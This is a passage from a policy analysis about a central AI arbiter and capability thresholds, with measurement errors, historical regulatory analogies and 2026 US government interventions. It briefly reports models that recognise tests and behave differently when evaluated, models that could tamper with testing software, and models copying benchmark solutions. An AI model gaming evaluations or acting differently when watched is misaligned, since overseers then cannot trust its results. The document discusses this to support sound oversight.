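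Evaluators can refuse to give a verdict in such cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. An arbiter with a legal deadline might not have that option. The same paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An arbiter could try this only if developers gave it access to their models' internals.

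### When the instrument is wrong

Even careful evaluators make mistakes that change their results. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it calculated time horizons. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, METR estimates a model's chance of success as

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's calculation had included a term that pushed β towards zero, which made the curves too shallow and overstated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent. If an arbiter had set a threshold at 12 hours, a model measured at 14 hours in February could have dropped to 11.2 in March, and the arbiter would have had to explain why it had delayed the release.

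METR then tried other reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. In another check, METR recalculated the result as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Counting these extra passes lowered the time horizon from about 12 hours to 9, because the formula then fitted a steeper curve.

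The longest tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, but they have the weakest data. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

OpenAI's experience with coding tests shows how an error can spread. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, to the harder SWE-bench Pro. Within months, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. Its automated review identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and experienced engineers identified 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

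Some of the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions. Others accepted incomplete solutions. The first flaw lowers scores and the second raises them, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for both. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 per cent. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent, up from 23.3 eight months earlier, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

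OpenAI acknowledges that such results inform its safety decisions. If an arbiter had made SWE-bench Pro compulsory on OpenAI's advice, every developer would have relied on the same faulty test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) warns that once regulators accept weak behavioural tests as evidence, later rules are likely to rely on them too. A regulator might also have to consult on a new rule before dropping a benchmark, which OpenAI could do with a blog post.

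Having other evaluators helped here. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

Outsiders could also inspect the tasks, which they can't do with a classified test. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders can't catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, assess the standard. This would keep the questions secret from developers while letting someone who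 didn't write them check for errors.

### How quickly a standard ages

A sound test can still go out of date. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled roughly every three and a half months. With a slightly slower doubling time of four months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/4) over *T* months.

| Time between revisions | Growth before the next revision |
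|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |
| 24 months | 64 times |

Suppose an arbiter sets a threshold at twice the time horizon of today's best model and revises it once a year. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a model will reach the threshold in four months. By the next revision, the best model will be at four times the threshold, and developers may still be using safeguards designed for a model that had just crossed it.

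A test can become outdated before its threshold does. A 20-hour threshold means the same thing all year, but evaluators can't apply it if their tasks are too easy. If a set has tasks up to four times as long as the best model can manage, then within eight months models would be able to do even the longest ones. In January, METR enlarged its set by a third, to 228 tasks, and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. The following month, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report.

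This arithmetic applies to software tasks. Nobody has shown that models' usefulness in a biology laboratory doubles every four months, and evaluators could not revise a laboratory test that often anyway. The trial by Hong and colleagues took nearly eight months from first session to publication. The quarterly review Hassabis proposed makes sense for cyberattack tests. But a biology standard should probably change when results from a new trial are published, with interim precautions if a much stronger model arrives first.

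### Authority before methods

The Institute for Security and Technology based an objection about sequence on these weaknesses in its June critique of OpenAI's federal plan. Congress can override state laws in a single sentence, but methods for measuring dangerous abilities will take years to build. If Congress overrides the state laws first, they will be gone before the federal system can work.

The plan calls for measuring loss of human control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Neither has an accepted test. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

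An authority without its own methods is also likely to borrow them. OpenAI's plan would have the government's testing centre develop its measurements with developers, using data the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral law would in effect be the industry's own regime if it were built on the industry's benchmarks. The institute would still let companies take part, but it wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say over the text.

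This is a good argument against giving a new arbiter exclusive power from the start, but a weaker one for having no arbiter until the science matures. Developers already make release decisions with the same imperfect tests, and waiting leaves those decisions with them. A public body would also struggle to develop good methods without access to unreleased models, which it may not get without some authority.

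Congress could reverse the order and let the body standardise scoring and reporting first, where developers already have usable results. The body could then set minimum thresholds for each field as tests became available. States would keep their own rules on a danger until the federal test for it had been shown to work.

### Provisional standards

Nguyen and colleagues also accept that there is no settled science of AI assessment, but they would have a standards body start work anyway. It would state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and its charter would require regular revision. It would certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a single benchmark on a given day.

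A snapshot of Heron would certify that it scored 17 points in March. A process certificate might require its developer to test the exact version it plans to release, keep full records of every attempt, repeat the tests after each major update, and watch for misuse after release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports this approach, pointing out that results for one version of a model do not carry over to later versions unless the developer keeps control of what has changed. It adds that someone independent should check the testing software, because a model that a company uses internally could tamper with it.

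But even if the process is certified, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model while the evidence is weak. A developer could follow every step and still get a score of 17 with an interval from 6.5 to 27.5.

A provisional ruling could do that. For example, an arbiter might set the threshold at 20 points for six months and apply it to the upper end of the interval. Heron would then need safeguards, because its upper end is 27.5. Its developer could try to avoid them by running a larger trial, but if the measured uplift stayed at 17, the trial would need more than 1,200 novices in each group to bring the upper end below 20. With the original 100 in each group, a model's measured uplift would have to be below about 10 points to avoid the safeguards. The rule is therefore much stricter than "20 points" suggests, and the arbiter should say so, because that strictness is a decision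 about how cautious to be.

Calling a standard "provisional" should describe the arbiter's confidence in the number, and developers should still have to comply with it. Otherwise a developer could treat every inconvenient standard as a draft.

The arbiter also has to decide in advance what happens if it misses its own revision date. OpenAI's plan would let developers release a model without penalty if the government did not finish evaluating it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this lets developers release models exactly when the regulator is overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would also suit a provisional threshold, because if the threshold lapsed, a developer that disliked it would gain by delaying its replacement.

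## How single arbiters have performed in other fields

Banks, aircraft makers, computer exporters and athletes have all worked under common standards that they could not rewrite. Official investigators have examined these arrangements in detail, but usually because something had gone wrong, so their findings cover failures more than successes.

| Field | What the standard settled | Who had to accept it | Who made the finding |
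|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | How risky a security was | Banks | Rating agencies, paid by the security's issuer |
| Aircraft | Whether a design was safe to fly | Manufacturers and, in practice, most foreign regulators | The American regulator, with help from the manufacturer's own employees |
| Computer exports | How powerful a computer could be before it needed an export licence | American exporters | Exporters, in the first instance |
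| Doping in sport | Which substances athletes may not take, and how laboratories test for them | Sports federations and governments | National agencies and federations, subject to appeal |

In every case in the table, someone with a stake in the outcome made at least part of the finding. An AI arbiter that set thresholds and tests but let developers judge their own models would have the same weakness.

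### Credit ratings in bank capital rules

A bank has to fund part of what it owns with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses. Supervisors wanted banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, so they needed a common measure of risk. They took one from private agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grade securities from AAA downwards. Under Basel II, an agreement that bank supervisors from the leading economies reached in 2004, a bank using the standard method needed

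capital = value of the security × risk weight × 8 per cent.

Securities backed by pools of mortgages had a risk weight of 20 per cent if rated AAA and 350 per cent if rated BB, the highest "junk" grade. A bank holding $100 million of these securities needed $1.6 million of capital at AAA and $28 million at BB.

Credit ratings gave investors a common scale, which saved them a great deal of work. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), which summarises a Senate investigation he led, reports that investors relied on ratings for products they could hardly analyse themselves, and that some pension funds were not allowed to hold junk-rated investments. Expected losses on AAA investments had historically been less than 0.05 per cent, or under $50,000 on $100 million, so $1.6 million looked like ample protection.

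The ratings were badly wrong for securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. According to Levin, by 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93 per cent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) covers the wider market for securities made from pooled debts. Moody's downgraded 36,346 of these in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

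Because the rules used the same ratings everywhere, banks made this mistake together. A 1.6 per cent fall in value was enough to use up the capital behind an AAA holding. A downgrade to BB then multiplied the capital requirement by 17.5, just when other banks also needed to raise money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, concluded that officials thought risk had been diversified when it had become concentrated. Rusch records in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the Commission also blamed lax supervision, heavy borrowing and collapsing lending standards, and that four of its members dissented.

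Credit ratings had no single arbiter, although they used a single scale. The rules treated a rating as final, but several agencies competed to supply it and the issuer chose which to pay. Levin quotes an S&P analyst who complained that a better model was late because staff had to "massage" the subprime numbers "to preserve market share". Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers had shopped around for a better rating. The episode is therefore at least as much evidence against letting developers choose their own evaluator as against a common standard.

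The agencies also corrected their mistakes late and all at once. In July 2006, S&P adopted a stricter model that required 40 per cent more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities, but it did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's also strengthened its model without retesting older securities, so the same grade meant different things depending on when it was issued. In July 2007 both agencies announced mass downgrades, and on 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities in one day. Levin considered the July 2007 downgrades the immediate trigger of the crisis. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that his subcommittee's bipartisan study reached a similar conclusion a year later.

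Alexander and Schauer's comparison with electric current implies that frequent small corrections would have been steadier. S&P has since promised to retest existing securities within a year of changing a rating model. An AI arbiter could adopt the same rule so that Heron, the invented AI model from earlier, would not keep a pass from a test the arbiter had abandoned.

Credit ratings easily met the first condition for a gain from coordination, since almost everyone accepted them. They did much worse on inspection and penalties, because the law prohibited the Securities and Exchange Commission from evaluating the rating agencies' models and investors could not sue over reckless ratings. But the errors were at least visible. Borrowers defaulted in record numbers throughout 2006 and 2007, so anyone watching could see that the ratings were wrong. A biological threshold for AI that was too lax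 might give no such warning.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on mutual recognition, which means that one authority accepts another's tests or certificates. They may still ask their own questions, but a manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same aircraft safe from scratch in every country where it sells it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and a Malaysian airline was carrying passengers on it about two months later. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 59 airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. U.S. airlines had only 74 of them, so about four-fifths of the fleet flew for foreign airlines based on a largely American safety finding.

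Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS pushed the nose down. It could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had removed references to it from the pilots' material.

Congress lets the FAA delegate some certification work to manufacturers, and Good Morning America reported that critics said this created a conflict of interest. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over the FAA among the five main factors in the committee's report. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the result regulatory capture. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson conceded that there was room for improvement but denied that the system was broken, according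 to Good Morning America.

Bad delegation only partly explains the failure. After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS, and their February 2019 draft found no breach of the rules. If they were right, an unsafe system had met the standard, and every regulator that accepted the FAA's certificate had accepted the same error. The committee's staff doubted that the FAA had fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had played it down. An Illinois auditor could likewise pass a dangerous AI model.

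The MAX was also the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Boeing argued in January 2019 that pilots moving from the previous version needed only to read material about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough and agreed to simulator tests, scheduled for 13 March. The second aircraft crashed three days before that date. AI developers also release new models as successors to old ones, and an arbiter would have to decide how much of the evidence about an earlier model still applies.

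After the second crash, regulators acted in this order:

- On 11 March, the FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to draw conclusions, and let the aircraft keep flying.
- By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded it. That evening the FAA said its review gave "no basis" for doing the same, and that no other authority had sent it data that would justify action.
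- On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told them that a part recovered from the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the aircraft at three o'clock that afternoon.

The foreign regulators apparently had no better data than the FAA, but they drew a more sensible conclusion from two similar crashes of a new aircraft, because a needless grounding costs money while a mistaken decision to keep flying could kill another 150 people. They could ground the MAX because mutual recognition had left them free to be stricter at home. This is good evidence for a common minimum standard that each regulator can exceed. It is weaker evidence that independent judgement catches errors early, since none of these regulators had grounded the MAX in the 132 days between the crashes.

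A dangerous AI model would be harder to deal with than the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators knew where all 387 aircraft were and could ground them all, which is impossible with a model that people have downloaded. Investigators also had wreckage and flight records that connected the two crashes. A cyberattack or an epidemic might leave no clear sign of which model had contributed, so foreign regulators might have no comparable evidence to act on.

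### Export thresholds for powerful computers

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive technology, an authority it used against two Anthropic models in 2026. In the 1990s it used the same authority to control exports of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. The threshold was a published speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so exporters could work out for themselves whether a machine exceeded it.

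| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000, up from 1,500 | Most exports; for countries such as China and Russia, military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |
| December 2003 | 190,000, up from 28,000 | The level agreed with other exporting countries, as applied by the United States |

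In testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Johnson (2000) described the 1996 change, and a later GAO report gives the figure for August 2000. The next increase was already the sixth revision since 1993, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and it lasted only a year. GAO calculated in *Export Controls* (2002) that seven revisions had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold in eight years, which works out to a doubling about every ten months.

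Hardware did outgrow the threshold over the decade, which is the usual explanation for the increases, but by 2002 the threshold was rising faster than the hardware. The president justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon sell machines that powerful. GAO asked the companies and found that only Unisys was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying group had also asked for the change. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said they lacked the resources. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of 1998 had already found that foreign suppliers did not freely sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to such countries, contrary to part of the case for the 1996 increase.

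The new threshold also had little to do with danger. Defence officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what the government could still control. Computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the American military's computing needs. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded in a 2001 report that computing power of 10,000 MTOPS, about a nineteenth of that limit, would significantly help China's weapons designers.

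The State Department defended the increase by arguing that controls no longer worked because buyers could link smaller machines together. A Defense Department analysis had found such clusters inferior to a single powerful computer. The Commerce Department maintained that the government's review had been thorough.

An AI arbiter would face the same argument as soon as a downloadable model reached its threshold. If an open-weight model already gave novices 20 points of uplift, Heron's developer would say that holding Heron back achieved nothing. The developer might be right, but 20 points would be as dangerous as before. The arbiter should therefore publish both the level it considers dangerous and the lowest level it can still control, and admit when the second has risen above the first. If it raised a single threshold instead, it would hide the fact that a dangerous level of uplift was already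 beyond its control.

Congress had tried to prevent careless increases by requiring the president to report each time on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports incomplete in *Export Controls* (1999), in 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The threshold still went up, because the law did not block poorly explained increases. Requiring an arbiter to give reasons helps outsiders criticise it, but somebody must also be able to send back a badly justified ruling.

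The unit of measurement also caused trouble. By 2002, officials and industry both regarded MTOPS as outdated, but Commerce said that replacing it required a change in the law. By 2006, the government had switched to weighted teraflops. Legislators who want a threshold for AI would do better to name the danger and let the arbiter choose the measure. The EU's AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission amend its computation limit without a new law.

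Enforcement was also patchy. GAO observed in 1998 that exporters had to decide for themselves whether they needed a licence, although civilian and military buyers in China are hard to tell apart. By January 2002, American officials still had more than 700 checks on exported computers to do, and the Chinese government set the schedule.

Exporting countries also set common thresholds by consensus through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that then had 33 members. Its threshold was still 28,000 when the United States raised its own to 190,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. The members agreed to 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that American rules now reflected this. Within a year, the common threshold had risen to that of the most permissive member. Better hardware may have justified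 part of the increase, but Anterola and colleagues fear the same sequence among AI developers.

Computers were an easier case than AI. An official could find a computer's speed in its specifications, but measuring the uplift from an AI model takes a trial with hundreds of people. AI models' time horizons have also been doubling more than twice as fast as the computer threshold did, so an AI arbiter that followed the market would have to revise its threshold even more often.

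### The prohibited list and the sports tribunal

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, comes closest to a single global arbiter. Governments and the Olympic movement each supply half of its public funding. It publishes one list of prohibited substances, accredits the laboratories that test for them and monitors the national agencies that enforce the rules. Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Switzerland. Before the first World Anti-Doping Code took effect in 2004, different federations and governments had their own lists and penalties, so an athlete could be banned in one sport for using a substance that another sport allowed.

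WADA meets more of the conditions than the other three arbiters. Its rules are public, and it revises its list of banned substances every year on a known date. A federation that rejects the code risks losing its place at the Olympics, and few could bear that loss. Many choices on the list are partly a matter of convention, because athletes care less about which stimulants are banned than about competing under the same rules as everyone else.

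In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a prohibited heart drug, in 28 samples collected over three days. China's anti-doping agency decided they had swallowed it unknowingly, probably in food from their hotel, and let them keep competing. *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine* (2024), published by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), says the swimmers came from different provinces and clubs and the doses were too small to help them. WADA could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but after consulting scientists and lawyers it decided it had no grounds, so the court never heard the case.

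When the Chinese doping case became public in 2024, WADA had to defend its own conduct. Its executive committee voted unanimously to appoint Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, as the reviewer, according to Swimming World's *WADA Appoints Independent Prosecutor to Review Handling of China Doping*. KSL noted growing scrutiny of his friendship with a colleague who had worked with the agency, while WADA insisted that he was "entirely independent". In *Investigation Report*, Cottier (2024) found WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable. But he found it "curious" that WADA had stayed silent about China's failure to follow the rules, according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*.

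USADA, the American anti-doping agency, objected that Cottier had no experience in the field and could not know what officials had said by telephone or in messaging apps. USADA was hardly neutral either, since its athletes compete against China's. Cottier may well have been right about the appeal, but an arbiter that picks its own reviewer will struggle to convince anyone who doubts it. The law that creates an AI arbiter could assign the choice of reviewer to someone else in advance.

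WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* later recommended changes in five areas, including arranging some out-of-competition testing that did not depend on national agencies or local laboratories. This addresses the weakness that all four fields share, since a national agency has an interest in clearing its own country's athletes.

The tribunal has also faced doubts about its independence. *Recap of the Pechstein Saga* (Goertz, 2020) describes the long legal campaign of Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater who lost her appeal against a doping ban. Pechstein argued that sports organisations had too much influence over who could sit as an arbitrator, and that athletes had to accept the tribunal if they wanted to compete. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that she had no real choice. A majority still found the tribunal independent enough, but the court ruled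 that the tribunal should have given her a public hearing.

In a later case, WADA appealed after swimming's international federation ruled in favour of the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. CAS banned him, but Switzerland's highest court set the ruling aside because the presiding arbitrator's tweets about Chinese people raised doubts about his impartiality. A new panel reheard the case, and WADA welcomed its decision. The Swiss court did not decide whether Sun had broken the rules. Courts could review an AI arbiter's rulings in the same limited way.

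An arbiter's mistakes may be harder to tolerate in AI policy than in sport. If an arbiter wrongly clears a swimmer, rivals lose medals, and officials can sometimes take those medals back years later. Athletes also cannot compete for an Olympic title outside the system, whereas an AI developer that dislikes a ruling can look for customers elsewhere, unless the arbiter controls access to a market the developer needs.

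## What happened when the United States decided centrally in 2026

The standards in finance, aviation, export control and sport were mostly public, even when people applied them badly. In 2026 the American government intervened several times in the testing and release of AI models without publishing the criteria it used.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Stated test | Could developers predict or contest it? |
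|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Removal of the testing centre's head | The White House | None published | It concerned a person, not a model |
| 5 May | Agreements to test models before release | The Commerce Department and five developers | None for release | Yes, because companies could decline |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The president; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) rules on each model | A classified cyber benchmark | They could ask about a model in advance, but the order gave them no right to challenge the answer |
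| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The Commerce Department, amid a struggle between presidential advisers | National security, without details | Anthropic had no warning and could only negotiate |
| Summer | Two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 | Administration officials | None published | No published procedure for either |
| 1 August | Framework for testing models | A group of agencies | Unpublished | Only companies that had seen it could predict anything |
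| 29 September | White House Accord | The president and six companies | The companies' own controls and audits | Yes, because it is voluntary |
| 15 October | Charter of the Super Intelligence Force | The four officials who lead it | None so far | It has made no ruling to contest |

### A testing centre without a settled head

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but officials worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Such ties are a reasonable concern in an examiner, but Burns had already dealt with the financial one, and a successor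 could conclude that the job depended on staying in favour with the White House.

On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements gave officials early information but no power to stop a release.

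The public soon learned less about this work. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the web page describing the agreements, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

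1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
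5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the time between then and public release. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical model Heron would not be covered for the uplift it gives novices in a biology laboratory. The order also forbids using the process as a compulsory licence and creates no rights enforceable against the government. But it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a developer could complete the review and still face an order from the Commerce Department.

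### Mythos and Fable go offline

Ten days later, the department showed how much power it already had. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every company's models over one narrow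 workaround, almost all new releases would stop.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a mistake. Anthropic also conceded that somebody would probably find a much broader workaround eventually. A cautious government could have decided that even a narrow workaround was unacceptable. But it would then have needed to tell other developers about that threshold and, if Anthropic was right about what GPT-5.5 could do, apply it to GPT-5.5 as well.

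Anthropic could hardly have predicted the order from its own testing. The American government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Unlike the computer exporters of the 1990s, Anthropic had no published Commerce Department limit to check its product against.

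Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence than they did.

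The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days to 30 June, while De Mooy's figure of 19 matches 1 July. In his letter, reported by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. He wrote publicly that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. Neither explanation included a test result. Other developers could learn from them that they should cooperate, but not how secure their models had to be.

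The secrecy also left the government open to suspicion. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic and the administration were still fighting two lawsuits, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that the June order was a punishment, and officials also delayed a model from OpenAI. But without a published threshold, the government could not easily show that it would have treated any other company the same way.

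### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks, and the administration then approved its wider release. CAISI again had only a peripheral role, according to Transformer. De Mooy observes that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. Officials were still writing the framework that the June order required. She thinks developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

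A delay before release does less damage than a recall, because customers have not yet built anything on the model. In that respect, the administration handled GPT-5.6 better than Fable. But it published no finding about either model, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated them differently because GPT-5.6 was safer or because OpenAI negotiated better.

The restricted stage also gave officials influence over who received new models first. By August roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access, and De Mooy notes that there were no published rules for choosing them. A bank with access could start repairing its software weeks before a competitor without it.

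### The secret framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers had not seen it, and that by September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it published. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

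Officials have defended the policy only in general terms. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the June order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. A Semafor columnist made a more specific case for secrecy. He argued that the reviews were really meant to give the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, which could help with both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. He also doubted that anyone could yet certify a model as safe, so he thought the government had little to hide.

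De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but she wants the government to publish:

- the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence;
- a maximum length for the review;
- the criteria for early access;
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

A developer would also receive written reasons, with sensitive details removed, and could appeal to another government authority. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

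The argument for a head start supports hiding the test questions and the flaws a model discovers, but it offers much less support for hiding the threshold. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning that the United States reviews any model that can take over a defended company network by itself, since OpenAI has published a similar threshold for years.

Publishing a threshold would help developers less than it helped computer exporters, though, because developers cannot run a classified test. De Mooy suggests a public screening test to tell developers whether to expect a review, and classified tests for the review itself. AISI's 32-step network attack could serve as the public test. Some developers would try to score just below its threshold, so officials would still need the right to examine a model that looked suspicious.

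Her proposal on deadlines is riskier. She would let a developer release its model once the deadline passed, unless the government invoked a specific legal power to restrict it. This would prevent indefinite delay, but an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by falling behind.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring of models during training and use, a team to check that the monitoring works, and outside scrutiny. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The Accord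 is a voluntary commitment to self-policing, so companies can continue to disagree about thresholds.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study the risks but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter has them work under existing legal powers, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

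The Force is also supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton has argued that being first would make the risks easier to address. That may be true of risks from foreign rivals, but the goal of staying ahead gives the Force a reason to approve an American model whose safety is in doubt.

Federal agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its own AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither step set a capability threshold.

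### The American centre and the British institute

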